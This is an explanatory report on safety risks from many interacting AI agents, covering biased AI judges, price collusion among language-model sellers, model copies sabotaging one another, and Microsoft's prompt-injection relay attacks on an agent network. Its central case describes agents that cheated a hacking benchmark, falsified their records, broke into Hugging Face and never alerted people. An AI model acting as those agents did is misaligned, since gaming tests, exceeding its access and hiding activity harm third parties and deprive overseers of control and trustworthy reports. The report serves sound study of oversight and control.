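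The proof is also about whether an agent's behaviour settles down, not whether it is safe. An agent could settle on something harmful, or keep changing its answers harmlessly. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues may be right that nobody will be able to guarantee that a very general AI is perfectly aligned, but the better reasons for thinking so are practical, such as the difficulty of understanding a large model or of saying exactly what people value.

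Even if perfect alignment is impossible, it does not follow that a varied population of AIs is safer. If nobody can predict one agent, nobody can predict a population of such agents. The preprint accepts that the proof also rules out steering an AI, yet concludes that it ensures people and friendly AIs can counteract harmful ones. The proof does not support that conclusion, because being unable to predict a system does not give anyone the power to correct it.

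The recommendation depends on a separate claim, that the probability of all agents becoming harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. This is the formula p^N for the chance that N independent backups all fail, and it doesn't hold if the agents' failures are correlated. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues state that the agents must be independent and have unrelated objectives. But unrelated objectives don't make the harms independent. An AI built to produce steel and one built to prove theorems might both take electricity that people need.

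The formula should also measure whether the harmless agents can stop a harmful one, not just how likely each agent is to be harmless. Even if nine out of ten agents are harmless, the tenth may start an epidemic. Whether the other nine can stop it depends on how much easier it is to attack than to defend, and on how quickly they notice it.

Keeping several different AIs may still make sense when nobody can guarantee that any one of them is safe, just as people divide their savings between banks. But that depends on how the AIs fail and what they can do for one another, which Turing's proof doesn't settle.

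### AI judges that favour similar models

There is more experimental evidence about detection, because companies and researchers already use AI models to grade the work of other models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions, relying on their own knowledge because they couldn't see the correct answers.

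Goel and colleagues measured similarity separately, using multiple-choice versions of the questions. They compared how often two models agreed with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

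All nine judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. One judge, a large Qwen model, judged that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and that a large Llama model was right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, the small Qwen model was right only 41% of the time, compared with 51% for the Llama model. Capable models tend to resemble capable judges, which explains part of the pattern. But similarity and score were still correlated after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge, so similarity accounted for roughly 12% to 42% of the remaining variation in scores.

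Judges can produce this result without any loyalty. If a judge makes the same factual error as the model it is marking, it will mark the false answer as correct. The same could happen when one AI checks another's computer code, and adding more checkers that miss the same errors wouldn't help.

AI judges may also recognise and prefer their own style. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier research in which models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling a text as the judge's own or another model's can also bias the verdict. Hiding who wrote a text should remove the effect of labels, but the judge may still recognise its own style or make the same mistake as the writer.

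An AI judge that prefers answers from its own model family may be biased, or those answers may be better. Researchers can test this with tasks that have verifiable answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes several attempts to separate bias from quality, including one that still found a preference for the judge's own family after adjusting for answer quality. It also argues that panels of judges from several families can correct for this bias without anyone needing to know the right score for every answer.

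*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that the best-known bias in AI judges, a preference based on the order in which they see two answers, had almost disappeared from the five 2026 language models it tested. But the length of an answer still biased all five. The paper also cites a finding by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) about Jev, a specialised judging model. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96% or so of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer.

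Using a panel of judges therefore helps only with errors that the judges don't share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. This shared bias remained after controlling for features such as length and formatting, so its cause is unclear. A company that used several AI judges to confirm that its model was honest might get agreement without independent evidence.

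However, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found clear differences in what its four AI judges preferred. Three showed a bias related to length, but the fourth, Skywork, did not. People who choose judges can use such differences if they measure them first.

### Whether errors grow more alike with ability

Goel and colleagues also examined 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for chance agreement. The pattern was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

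The finding agrees with that of Kim and colleagues, but the two studies used the same leaderboard, so they aren't fully independent. Jo and colleagues' objection that some questions are hard for every model applies here too. But Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may have changed since.

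As AI checkers improve, they may miss fewer mistakes. But more of the mistakes they do miss may be ones that other checkers also miss, and people may find these harder to notice.

Another experiment by Goel and colleagues suggests that a supervisor's different knowledge can partly make up for its lower ability. They trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had been specially prepared for the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, although the smaller models averaged only 79.2%. The gains were greater when the two models had made different mistakes beforehand, and some of this effect remained after the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy. However, this was ordinary training on language tasks, and the smaller models were not supervising an agent that hid what it was doing.

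### What checks between AI systems need

AI checkers must fail on different cases from the system they check. Owners can test this by planting known flaws in harmless code or records and counting the flaws that no checker catches. That count would be more informative than whether the checkers come from different companies, since even those that do often make the same mistakes.

The systems also need to be of comparable strength to defend people against one another. Detection is less demanding when checking work is easier than doing it. A modest model can compare a payment with an invoice even if a far more capable agent made the payment, but it will have more trouble if that agent also forged the invoice.

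Access to evidence can matter more than ability in catching an AI system's misbehavior. AISI's security team caught its misbehaving test agents because it could see the data leaving its own systems. A rival company that saw only the agents' public answers might have noticed nothing. Companies usually keep their code, internal records and models' reasoning secret, with good reason, since anyone who can inspect them might also copy them. Outside evaluators working inside a company, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow, could see more without the company having to reveal everything to a competitor.

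A checker, or whoever runs it, also needs a motive to report what it finds. A company gains when it exposes a competitor's dangerous product, but it may keep quiet about a flaw its own product shares, or about a customer that pays well. The checking AI may fail to report a problem it has noticed, particularly if it cooperates with the system it is supposed to watch.

Finally, people must be able to act on a report. Suppose a checker has a 90% chance of seeing the evidence of some misconduct, an 80% chance of recognising it and an 80% chance of reporting it. If people respond in time to 70% of such cases, one checker leads to a successful response 40% of the time. Three independent checkers raise this to 65%, but no number of checkers can raise it above 70%. To do better, a company has to decide in advance who may switch a system off, and accept that it will sometimes lose business over a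 false alarm.

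## When many AI systems act together as one

Competing AI systems can check one another only while they keep competing. A network of agents might combine its members' skills so well that it works like a single, more capable system that nobody runs. Agents might also collude against the interests of the people they are supposed to serve. Counting the models and their owners would not reveal either problem, because there would still be many of each.

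### General ability in a network of narrow agents

Developers mostly test one model or agent at a time for dangerous abilities. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that such tests could miss the arrival of AGI, by which they mean a general-purpose system that can do any task people routinely do. According to their *patchwork AGI* hypothesis, AGI may first appear as a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not general individually.

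In one example, four AI agents work together on a report about a company's finances. Agent A takes the request and divides the work. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income, and Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in those figures. Agent A then turns the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

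Such networks are likely mainly because of cost. The most capable general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Suppose a general model would produce the report for $1, and the four specialists cost 10 cents each. The network is cheaper as long as each of Agent A's three handovers costs less than 20 cents. If the general model's price falls to 50 cents, each handover must cost less than about 3 cents.

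How easily agents can hand work to one another depends on shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which help agents use tools and communicate. If these standards made handovers almost effortless, Tomašev and colleagues think networks could become complex faster than people built safeguards for them. A network could also gain abilities suddenly if someone introduced a better program for assigning tasks, even if none of its members had improved. People might be part of a network too, doing narrow or physical jobs for agents that set the objectives.

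Tomašev and colleagues would look for a patchwork AGI by checking whether a network routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, and does so across enough fields to count as general intelligence. The financial-report network meets the first condition but not the second. They would also track the hardest tasks groups of agents can complete, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether some agents form a stable, closely connected core. Somebody would need to see the whole network to do this, but a company normally sees only its own agents' side of each transaction.

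### Whether stronger models make the patchwork unnecessary

The premise that no single agent is general has weakened since Tomašev and colleagues wrote their paper. They noted that most models couldn't complete software tasks that would take a person more than three hours. By May 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the figure for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A single agent can now search for filings, read them, run code and write the report, so the work in the financial example no longer requires four agents.

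Groups can also perform worse than one well-informed agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts shared by all four agents supported the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent supported the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time.

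Cooperation helped more when agents could work on separate parts of a problem. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The group running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter as much computing. Much of the difference arose because the separate agents had instructions to search only the core of each project. For flaws in the core, the two methods were about equally efficient. The group missed nine of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found.

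Stronger models weaken the case for combining agents to gain ability more than the case for combining them to cut costs or gain access. A bank's agent can move money and a hospital's agent can read medical records. However intelligent each becomes, together they can do things that neither has permission to do alone. Tomašev and colleagues also expect that people may need to govern networks of agents that each already have general intelligence, because such a network could be more capable than any of its members.

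### Rules for a market of agents

One proposal would keep networks of AI agents inside controlled markets. Agents would trade services with one another, but data would enter and leave through monitored gateways, and a person would approve actions that could affect the outside world. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Before accepting a high-risk task, an agent would put down a deposit, and it would lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. If an agent gains $1,000 from misconduct and the overseer catches one case in five, the deposit has to exceed $5,000 to make misconduct unprofitable on average.

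Automatic "circuit breakers", like those on stock exchanges, would slow or stop the market if, for instance, transactions between agents rose suddenly. Agents would pay for the trouble they cause others, such as filling a shared database with text it already contains. Other software would search the record of transactions for signs of price-fixing.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the market is useful only if agents can affect the real world, and that each connection is also a possible way out. People may also be unable to approve requests fast enough. If 10,000 agents each request one approval an hour, and each request takes a person a minute to review, the market needs about 167 reviewers working without a break. Safe agents may also cost more to run than careless ones, so the market would have to make safety certificates valuable to buyers.

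The proposal has several layers of defence, which help only to the extent that their failures are uncorrelated. Its main attraction is that transactions between agents may be easier to regulate than reasoning inside one large model. But this works only if the agents interact through the channels that people monitor.

### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Some researchers think it is pointless to have superintelligent systems watch one another, because they would all collude. In 2022, Drexler called this view quite wrong when he republished an argument from *Reframing Superintelligence*. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a self-interested superintelligence.

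Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that share a history, communicate freely, and can see and respond to one another's actions. It is also easier if a plot can succeed without everyone's help. Drexler would reverse these conditions. People would ask many systems with different training, information and aims the same question. Some would propose answers, and others would look for faults in them. A single critic could expose a deceptive answer, so extra critics would help as long as they didn't all miss the same deceptions. The systems could communicate only through a few channels, and each would treat every question as new, so it couldn't reward or punish another for past behaviour.

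Drexler points out that this arrangement is practical because people already have good reasons to compare several answers and use independent critics. But he claims only that people can build groups of AI systems in which collusion fails, not that it will fail wherever there are many AIs. His argument is therefore more reassuring about a laboratory that designs the whole arrangement than about an open market, where companies want their agents to communicate and remember earlier dealings.

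### What capable systems could offer one another

The usual reply is that systems much smarter than people will find a way to cooperate if they all gain from it. Different goals wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose two AIs each want to control the world's resources, and neither gets anything it wants if people or the other AI control them. Both would prefer to overthrow people and toss a coin for the resources, since a 50% chance is better than none. They would gain nothing from the coin toss only if each wanted to prevent the other's victory as much as it wanted its own.

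Such a bargain needs trust, because the loser of the coin toss might ignore the result. People could also reward a system that exposed the plot. Suppose 20 systems plan to share a prize equally, and the plot fails if any of them reports it. If a system expects each of the other 19 to have a 10% chance of reporting, staying silent is worth an average of 0.7% of the prize to it, and a modest reward would tempt it to talk. If it puts each chance at 0.1%, staying silent is worth 4.9% of the prize.

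So the disagreement depends largely on whether AI systems could predict one another much better than people could predict them. If they could, they might make binding agreements that left people out. Drexler's restrictions on information and communication are meant to prevent this, but nobody can test them on superintelligent systems yet. Experiments with current models can at least show whether collusion requires a plan, a private channel or identical participants.

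### Language models that keep prices high

Competing sellers are a convenient test of whether AI systems will act together, because customers benefit when sellers don't cooperate. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that Fish and colleagues asked whether language models would keep prices above the competitive level without anyone intending it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) recounts that GPT-4 agents ran two competing firms for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents soon charged more than competitive prices without exchanging messages, and their notes to themselves showed concern about price wars. Small changes in the instructions affected how high prices went.

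Lee's own experiment tested whether this also happens when rivals use different models. Four sellers offered similar products that cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that would maximise their joint profit was 2.05. The sellers ran on cheap models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, set to the lowest level of reasoning the companies allowed. Each seller could see everyone's prices for the last 20 rounds but could not send messages. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times, with 200 rounds per run.

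A seller has a strong short-term reason to undercut the others. If it cuts its price to 1.50 while the others charge 2.05, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 per round, and each rival's falls to 0.08. But if the rivals then start to compete, everyone earns about 0.08, and within two rounds the seller loses more than it gained from one round of undercutting. Collusion is therefore easier when sellers make repeated decisions and can see each other's choices.

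Lee compared the sellers' extra profit with what perfect collusion would have earned them. Four Claude sellers got 79% of that amount, four Gemini sellers 72%, and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers got none, because their prices drifted above the most profitable level and never settled. High prices alone are therefore poor evidence of successful collusion.

Using different models didn't reliably protect customers. Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets of their component models, because Gemini started with the highest prices and kept them high. Those that included Claude were less collusive, because Claude started with lower prices and lowered them further when its rivals did. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than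 the average single-model market. DeepSeek and Claude charged slightly less than Gemini and earned more from the high prices it encouraged.

These sellers differed in design but had the same aim, role and information about prices. Lee's results therefore suggest that rival brands alone are not enough to satisfy Drexler's conditions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varies how patient the agents are and how much they know about their competitors' past prices. It finds that differences in patience undermine collusion, because the less patient agent has more reason to undercut. In Lee's market, a seller that valued each round's profit at less than about 54% of the previous round's would cut its price to 1.50 even if it expected its rivals to compete forever afterwards.

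Telling agents not to collude may not help much either. In one experiment, language models ran two firms selling two products, and the firms divided the market between them without communicating. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) builds on that experiment and compares pairs running the same model with pairs running models from different providers. According to Lee, the mixed pairs colluded about as much as the same-model pairs. Lee also reports that a written prohibition did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did.

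Anthropic found something similar with three to eight of its own agents selling identical goods. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. Removing the channel therefore removed the evidence of an agreement, but customers still faced much the same problem.

All of these experiments use simplified markets. Some evidence also comes from real markets, but it concerns older pricing software. Lee cites Assad and colleagues (2024), who found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose when both firms in a local pair adopted such software, but not when only one did.

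### When copies of one model fight

Copies of the same model don't necessarily share a purpose. Anthropic assigned three copies of a model to the same program and told each to translate it into a different programming language. None initially knew about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged one another's work. Some locked their rivals out of the computer.

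The outcome of the fights depended on the model. In 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed to a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. In many truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to resolve the conflict. Some Mythos agents locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

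The fights support Drexler's view that different aims can divide even identical systems. The truces give some support to his critics, because the newer models were better at discovering that a conflict was unnecessary and ending it. Their owners would have wanted these truces, but the same skill could be dangerous if the agents agreed on something their owners opposed.

Copies can also act alike without cooperating. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once to build a game, 18 of them gave their first version of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players can cooperate or betray one another, all the agents adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which reduced their rewards.

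### The message board of July 2026

The largest known case of collusion between AI agents took place at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, reconstructs how it developed.

On 7 and 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a secret code. The test's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they could all reach one internal system, and some noticed traces of other agents there.

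On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message in this system asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many expressed excitement at finding other agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, they began to call themselves a "swarm".

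Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the secret codes without doing the tasks. However, they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would examine their records and fail any that had cheated. OpenAI's scorer didn't do this, so the agents could have received full marks just by submitting the codes. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to make it look as if they hadn't cheated.

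They organised this work in ways that nobody had planned. About ten hours after posting the first message, the founder of the board met an agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and passed on its notes. That agent became the main organiser and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. The recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the main organiser.

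The agents also developed rules. They named owners for shared files, asked one another to wait, and vetoed steps that seemed too risky. When the owner of an important file stopped responding, another agent tested a backup, announced a countdown, and installed the backup after nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked that agent. Other attempts at coordination went badly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, received no answer, and went ahead. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove who they were.

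The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the attempt to deceive the scorer. Some agents were seeking information there about how the scoring worked. One found working login details on 10 July and a way into the company's systems early the next morning. Hundreds of others then stopped their other work to join the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at that stage. About 700 took part altogether. They divided the work into "lanes", and several agents coordinated the rest.

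Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think some outside process probably ended the agents' runs. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

### Agents that took risks and agents that declined

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that carried them out. Organisers therefore appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little time left and urged them to volunteer. One agent promised to take part but later tried to delay by two hours. Another agent reminded it that its score was already lost and that the results could save hundreds of others, and the first agent apparently gave in. A third agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but agreed after others pressed it to sacrifice itself.

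Several of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances and so had little to lose. But others gave help that could only benefit agents still running after their own work had ended, and Wijk and colleagues found few signs of free-riding. However, the agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment removed its own version just before finishing, because it judged the risk to its score too great.

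The agents encouraged one another to end their own runs for the sake of information, so they were helping the group's project more than protecting its members. This differs from *peer preservation*, in which an AI tries to stop people from shutting down or deleting another AI.

Most agents also joined the attack because they wanted information about the scorer or access to it, not out of loyalty. Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found that 97 had this motive, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers. Hundreds of agents with the same problem could thus form an effective group without caring much about one another.

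Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another continued to use stolen access but decided not to delete or restart the company's machines. When a third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request private data, a fourth vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the third agent obeyed. But refusals were rare. One agent reasoned that, although the attack was out of scope, it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

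The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that did. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting, at least one report would have been almost certain (99.8%). So either each agent was extremely unlikely to report, or the agents tended to make the same choice. Both explanations weaken the hope that one honest agent among many will raise the alarm.

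### What the attack shows about rival systems

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same internal OpenAI research model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's publicly released model. The agents therefore met most of the conditions that Drexler says make collusion easier.

| Condition that helps collusion | The agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Few participants | No, about 1,200 used the message board |
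| Success without everyone's help | Yes, the attack continued when one agent refused |
| Similar systems with similar aims | Yes, mostly one model, often facing impossible tasks |
| Free communication | Yes, although OpenAI had meant to prevent it |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Yes, over several days |

The attack shows that having many agents gives little protection by itself. It doesn't refute Drexler's argument, because no agent was assigned to catch cheats and none would have gained by exposing them. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations. That may explain some of their eagerness, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

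It is also weak evidence about systems from rival companies. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol joined a group made up mainly of another model, so collusion doesn't require identical weights, but OpenAI had made both models. A model from Google or Anthropic given the same impossible task might have had the same reason to join. But it would normally have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, and its owner might reward it for reporting the attack. A better test would give models from several companies different aims, let them communicate, and reward some of them for exposing the others.

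The attack offers a new kind of evidence for patchwork AGI. Wijk and colleagues think that the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run. The group's members had mostly the same skills, but they could pool time, information and a willingness to take risks. A network may therefore become much more capable than its members even if they are not specialists.

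### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company did not pay them, but it set the scope and dates of the investigation and could remove confidential information from their report. They believe the roughly 1,300 agent records they received cover just over 90% of the activity on the board. They couldn't experiment with the main model involved. In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified what they were doing. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could have missed subtler ones.

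There was so much material that the investigators also had to rely heavily on AI to analyze it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying without question. The investigators did not catch it lying, but doubt they would have noticed if it had. This is an example of the problem with AI judges that resemble the systems they judge. The number of messages and the order of events are therefore more reliable than the account of why the agents acted as they did, which might be too charitable to them.

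### A rehearsal for a takeover?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, gave the most alarming interpretation in his 2026 Hinton Lectures. He argues that the attack followed almost the same course that an attempted AI takeover would. The differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take full control. He thinks that if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could, the chance of a takeover would be about even, though he stresses that any such number is subjective.

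The comparison is convincing about how the agents organised themselves, but less so about their motives. The agents gathered allies, divided up work, broke into another company and learned to falsify their records, all without instructions from people. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks and only rarely about deceiving people. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some simply waited for it to return. The two missing steps are changes in the agents' motives, and the attack does not show how likely future training is to produce them.

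Agents could still help bring about a takeover without wanting one. Redwood Research warns that groups of agents might, in the near term, weaken a company's security, gain lasting access to its computers, or spread harmful ideas that later models pick up. A more capable or more ambitious system could then use what they left behind.

Breaking up one group may not be enough to prevent this. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that people later discovered another message board used by OpenAI's agents, and predicts that agents will find more ways to communicate as they improve. OpenAI had already erased one such board on 6 July by replacing the system that held it. Two days later, an agent that didn't know about the erased board founded the one that led to the attack.

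## Cascades and conflict between AI systems

AI systems can do serious damage together even if each one works as its owner intended and none of them collude. Suppose 10,000 homes each have an AI agent that charges the family's car when electricity is cheap. If the price drops at one in the morning and every agent switches on a seven-kilowatt charger, demand jumps by 70 megawatts. The price then rises sharply, so the agents all switch the chargers off, and when it falls they all switch them back on. Together, the agents could overload the local grid.

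Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call such behaviour emergent, because it comes from the interaction and nobody could deduce it from the parts. They warn that the whole can behave badly even when every part behaves well. The resulting harms can be sudden, such as a blackout, or slow, such as the growing social polarisation that they trace to the interplay of media, ranking algorithms and public opinion. Their study uses imagined scenarios, so it can show what might go wrong but not how often.

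### When a larger network becomes unstable

Robert May's *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972) showed that randomly assembled networks become less stable as they gain more species and more links between them. Ecologists had widely assumed that such growth made ecosystems more stable.

May's network has n members in balance. After a disturbance, each member would return to its usual level if the others left it alone. A share C of all possible pairs are linked, and each link pushes a member up or down at random. The typical strength of these pushes, s, is measured against the member's own tendency to return to normal. A large network of this kind is almost certainly stable if:

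s × √(nC) < 1

The product nC is the average number of partners each member has. Pushes in random directions partly cancel out, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose s is 0.2 and 10% of pairs are linked. With 100 members, each has about ten partners and s√(nC) is 0.63, so the network is stable. With 1,000 members, each has about a hundred partners and s√(nC) is 2, so the network is unstable. It becomes unstable at about 250 members, even though the individual members are no different.

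"Unstable" here means only that a small disturbance grows. The network might settle into a different pattern, swing back and forth, or lose some of its members, and the formula doesn't determine which.

The assumption that pushes go in random directions may also not hold for AI agents. Agents that run on similar models tend to react to the same news in the same way. If every push goes in the same direction, they add up instead of cancelling, and the condition for stability becomes s × nC < 1.

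| Network, with s = 0.2 | Random directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 members, 10% of pairs linked | 0.63 | 2 |
| 1,000 members, 10% of pairs linked | 2 | 20 |
| 1,000 members, 1% of pairs linked | 0.63 | 2 |

Any value above 1 means the network is unstable. The last row shows that a network can grow safely if its members don't gain more partners as it grows. A message board that every agent reads gives each agent more partners as the network grows, which makes the network less stable.

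### Why real ecosystems persist

A rainforest contains thousands of species and has lasted a very long time, so real ecosystems must differ from May's random ones. One difference is that their links have structure. If foxes become more common, rabbits become scarcer, which in turn reduces the number of foxes. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Stefano Allesina and Si Tang (2012) calculated that this pairing of opposite effects multiplies May's number by about 0.36 if link strengths follow a bell curve. That lowers the number for the 1,000-member network from 2 to 0.73, which makes the network stable. Real food webs also tend to have a few strong links and many weak ones, which keeps the typical strength low.

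Old ecosystems also look stable because species that couldn't live together have already died out or moved away. Their stability is therefore weak evidence that a newly assembled ecosystem will be stable. For example, the brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, which had never lived alongside such a predator.

A new network of AI agents from many companies should become more stable over time, as an ecosystem does, because the companies will remove agents that cause trouble. But they learn which agents to remove only when something fails, and the agents in the network change between failures. If companies replace their models every six months and a serious crisis occurs once every two years, three out of four generations of models will never face one. Companies can find troublesome agents sooner by deliberately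 causing small failures in a closed test network.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

The best-documented case of automated systems amplifying one another occurred in the US stock market on 6 May 2010. The main share indices, already down about 4% that day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

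At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's only target was to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling them, largely to one another. In a 14-second period after 2:45 p.m., they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but increased their holdings by only about 200.

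The selling program treated this activity as ordinary volume. If traders pass contracts around so quickly that volume rises from 10,000 to 50,000 a minute, a program with a 9% target sells 4,500 a minute instead of 900, even though there are no more real buyers than before. The investor's program finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

Then the futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. Individual shares had no such common safeguard. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels, with some shares selling for a penny and others for $100,000.

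In 2015, US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and said that these had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to "spoofing", the name for this practice. But his orders don't explain why rising trading volume led to still more trading, and the programs that passed contracts around were working as their owners intended. In May's terms, the pause worked because it briefly cut every link at once. It is harder to pause AI agents that deal with one another through thousands of separate websites.

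### Tests of large agent networks

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform where more than 100 AI agents, each acting for a person, posted in forums, sent messages and traded goods. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5, and had weeks of shared history.

In one test, the researchers sent a single agent a message framed as a relay game. The instructions were to send back its owner's private wallet data, choose another agent, and forward the message. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then they had made over 100 model calls at their owners' expense.

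In another test, the researchers manipulated one agent into posting that another agent was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to support the claim. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and the agent that posted it wrote more than a third of the comments. Some agents invented evidence. An agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

Checking with others didn't necessarily help. Three fake accounts told agents about an invented audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents sought and received confirmation, then handed over private information. One added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions.

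Caution spread too. One agent wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post, and other agents later used its wording to refuse attacks that had worked before. In a simple model, each affected agent passes a message to m others, and each of those obeys with probability p. One message then affects an average of 1/(1 − mp) agents, as long as mp is below 1 and the network is large. With two recipients and a 49% chance of obedience, the average is 50 agents. If warnings lower that chance to 40%, the average falls to five. A modest change in how often agents obey can therefore greatly shrink or enlarge a cascade.

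Microsoft also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to this general kind of manipulation in its simulated marketplace, while GPT-5 did poorly in the larger network. This suggests tests in simpler settings can be misleading, but doesn't prove it, because the two results involve different models.

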